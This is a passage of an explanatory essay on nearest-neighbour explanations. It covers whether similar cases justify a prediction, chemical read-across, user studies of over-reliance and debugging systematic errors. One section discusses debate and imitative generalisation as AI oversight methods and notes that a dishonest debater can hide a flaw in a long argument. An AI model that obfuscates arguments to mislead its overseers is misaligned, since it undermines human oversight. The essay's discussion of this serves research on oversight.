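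These results show that the argument's conclusion is too broad. An error rate is a checkable reason to believe an output, because anyone with fresh labelled cases can measure it. But it supports every output of the model equally, and would do so even if the system hid the neighbours. It also depends on the choice of group. The drinker is one of the people who weigh 70 kg, one of those who drank 5 units and one of those tested on a Friday, and the model may have a different error rate for each group. Choosing the relevant group requires deciding which respects matter, which is the original problem.

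### Trained intuition

People accept unexplained judgements from experts. A radiologist may see at once that a scan looks wrong but be unable to say why. It would be odd to demand more from a model than from a doctor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a proposal for a safer kind of AI, predicts that an AI's intuitive answers will often be more precise than explanations in terms of causes, but will generally remain uninterpretable, like those of human experts.

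Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, argued in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the subject has stable regularities and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. The expert's confidence is a poor guide. The same applies to k-NN, with labels in place of feedback. The reason to trust either the expert or the model is a record of being right on similar problems. Unlike k-NN, however, an expert can respond to a fact nobody planned for. A police doctor who learns that the breathalyser was faulty will discount its readings, but k-NN will keep using the affected records until somebody deletes them.

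### Two ways of knowing in AI oversight

AI safety researchers face this problem when people have to judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement to a single step that a human judge can check. The judge then decides who won.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who were working on debate at OpenAI, distinguished knowledge gained by reasoning step by step from knowledge gained by generalising from data. Debate suits the first kind, but in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes explained why it suits the second poorly. Suppose one debater says that a physics problem is easier to solve by thinking about energy, and the other prefers forces. Both are relying on experience of many earlier problems and have no argument to offer. The judge could settle the matter by going through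 all those problems, but couldn't do so every time such a claim comes up.

A k-NN prediction rests entirely on generalising from data, although the data are stored. Debate could check some of it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one AI system splits a claim into parts, and another either disputes one part or shows that the claim is too sensitive to its parts. The paper's example is a majority vote among published papers, and the same arithmetic applies to a vote among neighbours.

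Suppose a 99-NN model outputs "over" by 66 votes to 33, but the correct labels would have given "under". At least 17 of the 66 "over" labels must then be wrong, so a checker who picks one of them at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. Ten picks would find one about 95% of the time. If the vote were 50 to 49, a single wrong label could decide it, and the protocol would reject the claim as too sensitive.

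This is an efficient way to check labels, but Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree at the outset on how the parts of a claim settle the whole. For k-NN, the parties must agree that a majority of these particular neighbours settles the question, which Goodman would dispute.

Debate can fail even with step-by-step reasoning. In Barnes's experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could build a long argument whose flaw neither side could find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces this problem for arguments that do not depend on tiny changes in the probability of their parts. But Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was still no good solution, and that current models' debates break down after a few turns.

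Other researchers also treat knowledge from data as a gap in debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues concede that people may know some truths only through heuristics learned from many examples. They think this especially likely in AI research, where good taste in experiments is hard to defend by deduction. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that oversight methods should be able to take such reasons into account even when nobody can put them into words, but does not say how.

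### Imitative generalisation

Christiano and Barnes's proposed remedy is *imitative generalisation*, originally called "learning the prior". Instead of asking a model for answers, developers search for a set of instructions, z, that would let people work out the answers themselves. The best instructions are those that maximise

$$\log P_{\text{human}}(z) + \sum_{(x,\,y)} \log P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x, z)$$

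The first term is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing the data. The second is how well people predict the known labels y from the inputs x when they follow the instructions. People then use the best-scoring instructions to label new inputs, and a model learns to imitate their labelling.

The example of the six drinkers shows why the score needs its first term. "Over if the person drank at least 5 units" fits all six labels, and so does "over if units divided by kilograms exceeds 0.057". Suppose that people who follow either rule give each correct label a probability of 0.95. The data then add 6 × log 0.95 = −0.31 to both scores, so they don't favour either rule. But people who know that alcohol affects lighter people more might give the second rule a prior probability of 0.02 and the first only 0.001. The second rule then scores higher, with a total of −4.22 against −7.22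 for the first. It gives the right answer for the 68 kg person who drank 4 units and the 100 kg person who drank 5, while the first rule gets both wrong.

The winning rule is also a justification that people can check. It states which kinds of similarity matter, and a person has judged them plausible independently of how well they predict. The rule therefore supplies what is missing according to the third premise.

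Such instructions are hard to find for anything complicated. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described a guidebook for recognising dog breeds, which would have to explain in words what a neural network picks up from thousands of photographs. An instruction to copy the output of a large neural network would fit the data perfectly but explain nothing, so people would have to give it a low prior, and the search would need a better alternative to find. Barnes suggested using a neural network with notes on what each part detects, such as fur or pointed ears. But someone then has to make sure that the notes are true, which is itself a hard problem. The method also inherits any mistakes in people's sense of what is plausible.

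Barnes said in 2021 that nobody had a version of imitative generalisation that seemed likely to work. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes it one step in a larger plan and warns that the most helpful instructions may be opaque, such as an order to run a certain physics simulation. A later exposition, *notes on learning the prior*, treats it as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan still lists it as a possible approach, but cites only the original proposals from 2020 and 2021. Nobody has yet shown it working on a hard problem.

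### Chemicals judged by their neighbours

Toxicologists have faced the same question in practice. *Read-across* predicts the toxicity of an untested substance from tests on similar substances, which saves money and reduces animal testing. It is nearest-neighbour prediction, often with a chemist choosing the neighbours.

A nearest-neighbour prediction of the solvent hexane's toxicity would be wrong if it compared chemicals by structure, but right if it compared them by breakdown product. Hexane is a chain of six carbon atoms, so its closest neighbours by structure are pentane, which has five, and heptane, which has seven. In 1980 Yasuhiro Takeuchi and colleagues exposed rats to equal concentrations of the three for 16 weeks and found that hexane was far more toxic to the nerves than the other two. The body turns hexane into 2,5-hexanedione, which damages nerves. Another solvent, 2-hexanone,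 contains an oxygen atom and looks less like hexane than pentane does, but it breaks down into the same product and causes the same disease.

REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, therefore requires a company that uses read-across to document why the substances should behave alike, not just list them. The reason may be a shared chemical group, common breakdown products, or a steady change in potency from one member of a series to the next. The European Chemicals Agency assesses that explanation and the evidence for it, and does not accept structural similarity on its own. A reviewer who doubts a claim about breakdown products can ask for an experiment on liver cells instead of having to trust whoever chose the neighbours.

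In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld, Thomas Hartung and colleagues claimed that automated read-across could outperform animal tests. They described each substance by a list of its structural features, and measured the similarity of two substances as the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two molecules that share six of the eight features found in either one score 0.75. The simpler of their two models predicted a hazard from the most similar substances with known results, and had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hazardous and on harmless substances) of 70–80%. The other model also used data on other hazards and properties, and reached 80–95% across nine hazards. When laboratories repeated an animal test, they got the same result 78–96% of the time, but only 50–87% of the time for hazardous substances.

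Vinicius Alves, Alexander Tropsha and colleagues objected in 2019 that the work did not follow accepted practice for cleaning chemical data and validating models, and that outsiders could not reproduce it. Luechtefeld and colleagues replied that their critics were applying standards meant for small traditional models to a different kind of method.

The two figures also measure different things. Agreement between two animal tests measures how noisy the test is, while the model's score measures how well it matches labels from company dossiers. Companies had filled some gaps in those dossiers by read-across, so part of the model's score may come from reproducing earlier judgements of similarity. The figures show that animal tests are a less certain standard than many people assume, but not that the model is better at predicting harm to humans, since neither figure measures that.

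Read-across requires a reason specific to the substance, so even a fully reproducible accuracy of 95% would not be enough. Regulators have a separate route for statistical models. Under the principles that OECD countries adopted in 2004, such a model should have a defined outcome, an unambiguous algorithm, a stated range of substances to which it applies and measured performance. An explanation of the mechanism is expected only "if possible".

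## What neighbour explanations do to people's decisions

A regulator who distrusts a list of similar chemicals can ask for more evidence, but someone shown neighbours beside a loan decision or a bird identification usually has to decide how much weight to give them without it. For more than twenty years, researchers have run experiments on how people respond to these explanations. Some experiments asked people how much they liked the explanation, and some tested whether it helped people predict the model's output. Others measured how often people decided correctly with the model's help, or rejected its advice when it was wrong.

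If a model is right nine times out of ten, a person who accepts every output will decide correctly 90% of the time but never catch an error. Researchers call accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance*. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that asking people about trust measures neither, since people may trust a system a lot just because it agrees with them.

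### Liking the explanation

The early trials took place in Dublin and mostly measured what people thought of the explanations. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, built a system that predicted blood-alcohol levels and compared explaining its predictions by similar cases with explaining them by rules. The cases scored significantly better.

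Doyle and Cunningham evaluated the bronchiolitis system in a clinical setting and found that its explanations made it more useful to practitioners. The system showed text and a confidence estimate beside its precedents, so we can't tell from the result how much the precedents contributed.

Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) ran a preliminary evaluation of a similar combination in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*. Being right mattered to users' confidence, and notes of caution appeared to reduce it. The system added these notes when it was uncertain, which is when confidence ought to fall. A designer who aimed only to raise confidence would therefore remove the notes, even though they are the part of the explanation most likely to help users catch an error.

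Neighbour explanations can also persuade people to act. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment from 2000 in which Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues tested 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation. The recommender predicted a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes, so the stored cases were other viewers. Explanations based on these neighbours did best at making people say they would see the film, slightly better than those based on features such as the actors.

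None of these results shows that people decided better.

### Predicting the model

People shown a query's neighbours can work out a k-NN model's output by counting the votes. Predicting the output for a different query is a harder test of whether the neighbours help, because that query will have different neighbours.

The closest experiments used cases other than nearest neighbours. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of models for text and tables, with and without five kinds of explanation. Prototype explanations helped people predict a model's output after a change to an input they had just seen. Feature attributions from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, helped on the tables. Most other comparisons showed no clear benefit, and people's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

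Greta Warren and colleagues taught people about blood alcohol by explaining a series of predictions, then tested them on new cases. According to Kenny and colleagues, people who had seen counterfactuals got 63.6% right, compared with 61.4% for those who had seen causal explanations and 59.0% for those who had seen no explanations. The system used a standard formula for blood alcohol, so predicting its output was the same as giving the right answer. The gain of 4.6 percentage points from counterfactuals is small, but people had to apply what they had learned without further help. Neither experiment tested an ordinary list of nearest neighbours.

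### Deciding whether a label is right

Giang Nguyen, Anh Nguyen and colleagues ran three experiments that measured decisions directly. In each one, a person saw a photograph with the model's label and decided whether the label was right.

The first study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), tested 320 lay people. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, which mostly show familiar things, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each task had five groups. One group saw only the model's label and confidence, three also saw a heat map, and the fifth saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Each person judged 30 photographs, some of which the researchers had altered to fool the model.

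On ImageNet, people shown neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people shown no explanation and 72–74% for people shown heat maps. People did significantly better with neighbours than with two of the three heat maps. But on dog breeds, people shown neighbours were right 57.2% of the time, significantly less than the 61.7% for people shown no explanation.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, ran a larger experiment with 709 people, about 60 for each display and task. This time one model was a real k-NN classifier with k = 20, and its users saw up to five of the neighbours that had voted for the winning label. Another model, CHM-Corr, re-ranked the 50 nearest images by comparing small patches, and its display marked the five pairs of patches it had compared. Users of a third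 model, an ordinary neural network, saw no explanation.

On photographs of birds, users who saw k-NN explanations rejected only 33% of the wrong labels, compared with 41% for users who saw no explanation and 53% for users who saw matched patches. These groups are not strictly comparable, because each model made different errors and its users saw different photographs. A more controlled comparison showed users the same kind of neighbours with and without the matched patches marked. On birds, users were 69.7% accurate with the marks and 65.7% accurate without them. On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference.

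The third experiment tested which classes the neighbours should come from. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, recruited 60 lay people to judge whether a model's bird labels were correct. One group of 33 saw five similar images from the predicted class. The other 27 saw one similar image from each of the model's top five classes. The first group rejected 22% of the wrong labels and the second group rejected 49%.

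The table shows how often people in the three experiments accepted right and wrong labels. It leaves out the deliberately altered photographs. The last column is the difference between the two rates, which is larger when people are better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

| Task | What people saw besides the label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
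| ImageNet, 2021 | confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46.4 |
| ImageNet, 2021 | three neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 52.6 |
| Dog breeds, 2021 | confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.9 |
| Dog breeds, 2021 | three neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 |
| Birds, 2022 | confidence only | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31.1 |
| Birds, 2022 | neighbours from k-NN | 96.3% | 66.8% | 29.5 |
| Birds, 2022 | neighbours with matched patches | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39.4 |
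| Birds, PCNN | neighbours from the predicted class | 91.0% | 77.7% | 13.3 |
| Birds, PCNN | neighbours from five likely classes | 79.8% | 50.7% | 29.1 |

Seeing neighbours from the predicted class made people more willing to accept labels for images of dogs and birds, whether the labels were right or wrong, but helped them distinguish right labels from wrong ones on ImageNet.

### Why the predicted class invites agreement

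A search limited to the predicted class returns the most similar images in that class, whether or not the label is right. If the model has mistaken one species of tern for another, the display shows five terns of the wrong species that look much like the one in the photograph. The display would look almost the same if the label were right, so it gives a person hardly any reason to change their mind.

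The display is more informative when the wrong class looks different from the object in the photograph. In one ImageNet example, the model labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The neighbours showed the blue and orange pattern of lorikeets, which the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see the mistake.

The problem is likely to be worse when the model is itself a k-NN classifier. k-NN assigns a label because similar training images have it, so its errors tend to come with convincing neighbours. A neural network, by contrast, may assign a label even though no training image with that label looks much like the query.

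The same effect occurs with the 68 kg person who drank 4 units, whom the model wrongly classifies as "under". A display limited to "under" cases would show C and E. C looks like good evidence because C also drank 4 units and weighs only 7 kg more. The display would leave out A, who was over the limit and is closer to the query than E is. Seeing A would show that the case was less clear than it seemed, though it wouldn't prove the model wrong.

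### The price of more doubt

Neighbours from several classes also made people reject more of the right labels, and the cost of this depends on how often the model is wrong. Half of the photographs sampled for the PCNN experiment had wrong labels, but the classifier is right on 88.6% of the birds in the full test set. Suppose people judged 1,000 of those birds and accepted right and wrong labels at the rates in the table:

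| Display | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted class only | 89 | 80 | 83% |
| Five likely classes | 58 | 179 | 76% |

The wider display would catch 31 more errors and raise 99 more false alarms. It would be worth using if a missed error cost more than about three times as much as a false alarm. Both groups would make fewer correct decisions than somebody who accepted every label. (People might become more trusting if they met fewer errors, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

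The 2021 result for dogs also changed when Nguyen and colleagues adjusted it to match how often easy and hard photographs occur in the full dataset. People shown neighbours then reached 82.9% accuracy, the best of any group and slightly better than the 81.1% from automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold. Most labels in the full dataset are right, so a display that encourages agreement raises accuracy even if it makes people worse at spotting errors.

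One way to limit the damage is to ask people only about the cases where the model is unsure. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen estimated in 2022 that this raised k-NN accuracy on ImageNet from 85.95% for the model alone to 87.24% for the model and people together. On birds, accuracy fell from 87.40% to 86.66%, because lay people could not improve on the model even where it was unsure.

### Incomes and biographies

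Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used data that people can read. Half of their 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from a table of facts such as age and occupation. The other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's prediction. The prediction came with feature attributions from LIME in eight cases and with the two nearest training cases in the other eight. The model was right on ten of the 16.

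| Task | Person alone | Model alone | With feature attributions | With two neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People did better with neighbours than they or the model did alone. They can't have done this just by copying the neighbours' labels, which would have given about 60%. However, no group saw the prediction without an explanation, so part of the gain may have come from the prediction itself. The sample was also small, and the improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but only marginal for incomes (p = 0.07).

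Unusually, the display showed both the true label of each neighbour and the label the model gave it. The model had mislabelled both neighbours in 23 of the 78 trials where its prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 trials where it was right. People reached the right answer in 20 of those 23 trials, but in only 14 of the other 55 trials where the model was wrong.

This warning may explain a conflict with an earlier experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, who found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature attributions did. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed only examples the model had labelled correctly, so their participants could never see the warning.

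A k-NN system could give the same warning by predicting each neighbour's label from the other stored cases. In the drink-drive example with k = 3, this check predicts the wrong label for C, D and E. The correct output for the 70 kg drinker is based on A and B, which both pass the check, while the wrong output for the 68 kg person is based on C and E, which both fail. Six invented cases are weak evidence, but the check would be easy to test on real data.

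Participants had already answered alone, so Chen and colleagues could also see who changed their minds. When the model was wrong and the person had first been right, people shown neighbours kept the right answer in 50% of income trials and 75% of biography trials, compared with 43% and 41% with feature attributions. When the model was right and the person had first been wrong, people shown neighbours switched to the right answer in 67% of income trials and 58% of biography trials, compared with 71% and 72% with feature attributions. People followed the model less when they saw neighbours, which usually helped in a test where the model was wrong so often.

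People did not always prefer the explanation that helped them more. Eleven preferred feature attributions, ten preferred neighbours and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature attributions had done better with neighbours.

### Doctors and skin lesions

In 2020, Philipp Tschandl, Harald Kittler and colleagues asked 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, to choose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions. Participants answered first without help and then with one of several kinds of support. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw a model's probability for each diagnosis, but did not improve significantly when they instead saw similar images with known diagnoses.

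In the comparisons with birds and dogs, everybody saw the model's label. In this trial, doctors could read an answer from the probabilities but had to work one out from the similar images. Retrieved images may be less likely to lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis if they come without a predicted label, but here they also did little to help doctors reach the right one.

When the researchers deliberately made the model's output faulty, the probabilities misled doctors at every level of experience, including experts.

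### Whether the decision seems fair

People affected by a decision may care about how somebody made it as well as whether it was correct. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan or a promotion, or made some other unwelcome decision. They compared four kinds of explanation:

- how much each fact about the person counted
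- how much each fact would have to change to alter the outcome
- statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation
- the most similar past case

In one case-based explanation, an insurer told a driver called Sarah that she did not qualify for the cheapest premium, and described a similar customer, Claire, who had been in an accident. Some of the 19 people interviewed in the laboratory objected to this kind of reasoning. One said that a colleague doing badly after a promotion did not mean the next person would too, because other things could have affected the colleague's performance.

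Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw one kind of explanation or none, and the kind made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people compared all four kinds for the same person, and case-based explanations tended to get lower ratings. Many organisations would give a customer only one kind, so the first experiment is closer to ordinary use.

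In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested similar explanations on more than 160 online workers, using a real model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Their case-based explanation showed how many matching past cases supported the prediction. People again judged decisions less fair when they were explained this way.

A low rating does not necessarily mean the explanation is faulty. One case is weak evidence about another person, and an insurer can learn very little about Sarah from Claire's accident. One version of the model that Dodge and colleagues tested also counted race against Black defendants, so its decisions deserved criticism. They found that different kinds of explanation were better at exposing different problems, such as bias throughout the model or unequal treatment in a particular case. Neither experiment used an instance-based model, so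 the decisions were not based on the similar cases people saw.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments' results are easier to reconcile if the effect of neighbours depends on whether people can judge the similarity for themselves. Most people can see that a bee-eater lacks a lorikeet's colours, and neighbours helped them on ImageNet. They can also compare two people's jobs and working hours. But few can tell similar species of tern apart, and with birds and dogs the neighbours mostly made people more willing to agree with the model. Marking the matched patches helped on birds, where people needed to know what to compare, but made no significant difference on ImageNet.

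One result that does not fit comes from the 2022 experiment, where k-NN users scored 75.8% on ImageNet and users who saw no explanation scored 81.6%. But the two groups judged different models and different photographs. The 2021 experiment is better evidence on this point because it gave every group the same model and the same pool of photographs.

In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Neighbours help with this when a person already knows which features of a case matter. A fortiori cases require the same knowledge.

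Expertise should therefore help, but there is little evidence that it does. In the 2021 experiment, people said before each photograph whether they knew the class. When shown neighbours, they were right on 56.4% of the photographs labelled with a breed they knew and 57.8% of the rest. However, someone who has heard of a breed may still be unable to identify it. Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw neighbours scored 76.7%, against 68.0% for the five who saw heat maps, but these groups were very small, and the researchers were experts in the methods, not in the subjects of the photographs.

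Chen and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a task may benefit from seeing that the model got the neighbours wrong, since noticing this requires no knowledge of incomes or professions. In their experiment, the five people who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with neighbours.

### The evidence in 2026

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments up to 2025 that measured reliance by what people did, and found only 22 that met their criteria. Seven reported that the explanation or other aid made reliance more appropriate, five reported a negative effect and six found no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 tested novices. The experiments used different measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

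In most of the studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study. In the experiments with dogs and birds, people answered only once, after seeing the advice. Someone who accepted a wrong label may have been misled by the neighbours or may have believed the label anyway, so only the difference between groups shows how much the display contributed.

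Image experiments usually compare neighbours with heat maps, which are a weak baseline. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments and found that heat maps sometimes improved performance but often had no effect or made it worse. Neighbours that beat a heat map may therefore be no better than no explanation at all, and an experiment needs a group that sees no explanation to find out.

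Such experiments are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for the participants. They gave 14 models versions of five published experiments, including Chen and colleagues'. For the income task, each model judged cases under three conditions: the case alone, the case with a prediction and feature attributions, and the case with a prediction and two neighbours. Kenny and colleagues then compared the order of the model's three scores with the order of people's scores, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order).

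All 14 correlations were positive, and four models reproduced the human order exactly. This is weaker support than it sounds, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and three of those correlate positively with the human one. The human order is also uncertain, since people's scores when working alone and when given feature attributions differed by only half a percentage point. For eight of the 14 models, the range of plausible correlations was entirely above zero.

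The biographies were a poor test because the models identified professions so well on their own that advice could add little. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the people. Their comparison used overall accuracy, so it does not show whether a language model that sees only neighbours from the predicted class accepts wrong labels as readily as people do.

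## Using neighbours to find systematic errors

Neighbours can help a person judge a single answer, and a developer with hundreds of wrong answers can also use them to group related errors. A *systematic error* is a mistake that recurs on a recognisable kind of input because of a single cause. Correcting that cause can fix many answers at once.

k-NN suits this work because a developer can search in both directions. They can look up which stored cases voted for a wrong answer, and then every other query on which those cases voted.

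### Four causes

| Cause | What the neighbours look like | How to check | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels | Close to the query, but with labels that seem odd | Go back to the original records | Correct the labels |
| Gap in the stored cases | All unusually far away | Compare the distance to the k-th neighbour with its normal value | Collect more cases |
| Irrelevant cue in the distance | Alike in something that should not matter | Change only that feature and see whether the neighbours change | Remove the cue or reduce its weight |
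| Hubs | The same few cases for very different queries | Count how often each case is a neighbour | Adjust the distance or the votes |

Suppose a clerk has mistakenly entered A as "under" in the drink-drive data. With k = 3, the 70 kg drinker and a 66 kg person who also drank 5 units are now both wrongly classified as "under", by two votes to one. The "under" votes come from A and C in both cases, which narrows the search to those two records, but only the original breath tests can show which one is wrong.

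Errors caused by a gap in the data look different. A person of 110 kg who has drunk 6 units is under the limit (0.055), but 3-NN outputs "over" on the votes of D, B and C. All three labels are right, but the neighbours are too far away. The third is at a distance of 4.03, compared with 1.12 for the 70 kg drinker, because nobody in the data weighs more than 84 kg.

If the developer added a column for the pub where each person drank, it would introduce an irrelevant cue. The neighbours of a wrong answer might then all come from the same pub as the query. To test this, the developer can change only the query's pub. If the neighbours change, the pub is influencing the answer.

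The fourth cause is hard to see in a table with two features because it comes from how distances behave when there are many features.

### Why distances become alike

With many independent features, all distances tend towards the same value. Each feature adds something to the distance, and the unusually large and small differences largely cancel out. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives the standard approximation for m features:

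$$\frac{\text{spread of distances}}{\text{average distance}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{2\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the squared difference between two random cases on one feature. If every feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, μ is 1/6 and σ is 0.197, so the ratio is about 0.59/√m.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, generated 10,000 random cases of this kind and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another. The last column of the table gives the skewness of those counts. Skewness is 0 if the counts are symmetric around the average and large if a few cases have very high counts.

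| Features | Average distance | Spread | Spread ÷ average | Skewness of neighbour counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 34% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.24 | 13% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 6% | 5.45 |

As features are added, the average distance from the query to other points grows, but the spread of those distances stays the same. With 100 features, a very small change to the query can therefore reorder its neighbours. Lopez Fune found this in artificial data with up to 10,000 features, where slight changes to the query replaced the nearest neighbour more often as features were added.

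Real data usually behave better than this, because their features are correlated. Radovanović and colleagues tested a collection of handwritten digits that has 216 features but varies in only about eight independent ways. The skewness of its neighbour counts was 0.83, and it rose to 5.49 when they shuffled the values within each column, which destroys the correlations. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reports that the contrast between near and far points also remains strong in data where most values are zero. k-NN can work very well on embeddings with hundreds of numbers, such as those that gave over 86% accuracy on ImageNet. The length of an embedding is therefore a poor guide to how far its distances have concentrated, and a developer should measure their spread directly.

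Concentration also affects the check for gaps. A distance of 4 may be normal in an embedding, so the distance to the k-th neighbour is informative only when compared with the same distance for other queries.

### Hubs

A *hub* is a stored case that appears among the k nearest neighbours of far more cases than average. The average number of appearances is always k, because every case has k neighbours. If a few cases appear very often, many others must appear rarely or never.

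Hubs tend to be cases near the centre of the data. The average squared distance from a case to all the others is its squared distance from the centre plus the average squared distance from the centre across the whole dataset. With 100 features of the kind in the table, that dataset average is 100/12 = 8.3. A typical case is about √(8.3 + 8.3) = 4.08 from the others, while a case with a squared distance of 6.9 from the centre is about √(6.9 + 8.3) = 3.90 from them. Roughly 3% of cases or fewer are that close to the centre.

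The difference of 0.18 is three-quarters of the spread, which is 0.24. By a rough normal approximation, the more central case is among the five nearest neighbours of about 13 of the 10,000 other cases, while the typical case is among those of fewer than two. The correlation between the number of cases that have a given case as a neighbour and that case's distance from the centre is −0.87 with 100 features, but only −0.02 with three.

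Radovanović and colleagues found the same pattern in 50 real datasets, except that the hubs usually lay near the centre of a cluster instead of the centre of all the data. A set of 2,000 film reviews described by 11,885 word features had a skewness of 8.8.

A "bad" occurrence is one where a case is a neighbour of a case with a different label. The total share of bad occurrences in a dataset was almost unrelated to how skewed the counts of neighbour occurrences were (a correlation of −0.08). It correlated much more strongly with how often cases in the same cluster had different labels (0.85). Hubs can therefore concentrate disagreement in fewer records, though they do not seem to create more of it. This makes the errors more systematic and gives a developer fewer records to check.

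A bad hub can have a correct label. In the drink-drive data with k = 3, D is a neighbour of all five other cases and votes the wrong way for C and E. D's label is correct, but D lies in the middle, close to the true boundary. A hub may also be a sensible answer to many queries. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) finds that the hubs in next-word prediction are common words, which follow many different passages.

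*Antihubs*, at the other extreme, are stored cases that are never a neighbour of any other. *GICDM* (2026) reports that their share also grows with the number of features in standard artificial data. Antihubs can make repairs fail, because a case that a developer adds to fill a gap may never influence a prediction.

### From one error to a pattern

A developer can work from a single wrong answer to its cause in five steps:

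1. Look at the neighbours of the wrong answer.
2. Check whether they share a possible cause, and whether it is rarer in the rest of the data.
3. Collect the other labelled queries that have these neighbours or share the suspected cue, and count the errors among them.
4. Repair the labels, the stored cases or the distance.
5. Test the result on fresh data, including inputs that the repair could have harmed.

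*Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) reports a case that follows most of these steps. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from Google, on 1,666 pairs of sentences to decide whether the first sentence in each pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used BERT's embeddings to find neighbours, but the neighbours played no part in its predictions, so they could only suggest the cause of an error.

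In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air. The second states that his feet are not touching the ground. The correct label is "entailment", but BERT predicted "contradiction".

The four nearest training pairs all had the label "contradiction" and mentioned purple and black. They otherwise had little in common, describing boxers, a woman drinking from a bottle, a woman with dogs, and a runner. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction. They checked this with LIME, which scored the colour words among the most important for the wrong answer.

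To fix this, they added training pairs collected by other researchers. Crowdworkers had made the smallest change to each original pair that would alter its label, which weakens any link between a label and an incidental word. After training on the enlarged set of 8,330 pairs, BERT predicted "entailment", and LIME no longer assigned weight to the colours.

The repair introduced a new error. One pair ends by describing a man who is dressed up for a night out "while the other is not". The original BERT correctly predicted "neutral", but the retrained model predicted "contradiction". All four of its new neighbours contained the word "not", and three had the label "contradiction". LIME again confirmed that this word was the cue. Rajani and colleagues put the frequency of "not" at about 37% in the original training data and 60% in the enlarged set. On entailment pairs that contain a negation, accuracy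 fell by 10%.

The evidence is better for "not" than for colours. For "not", they counted how common the word was and measured the damage on a whole group of inputs, but for colours they report only one error, its neighbours and a LIME map. The sentences describe photographs and often mention what people are wearing, so four neighbours with colours might not be unusual. A count of colour words under each label would have settled the question.

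BERT may have got the corrected answer from another superficial resemblance. After the repair, the four nearest neighbours of the jumping-man example all had a negation in the second sentence, as the example itself did, and all had the label "entailment".

To make such comparisons easier, the tool in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) shows a map of the sentences closest to a surprising example and marks their labels with different shapes.

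### Finding wrong labels

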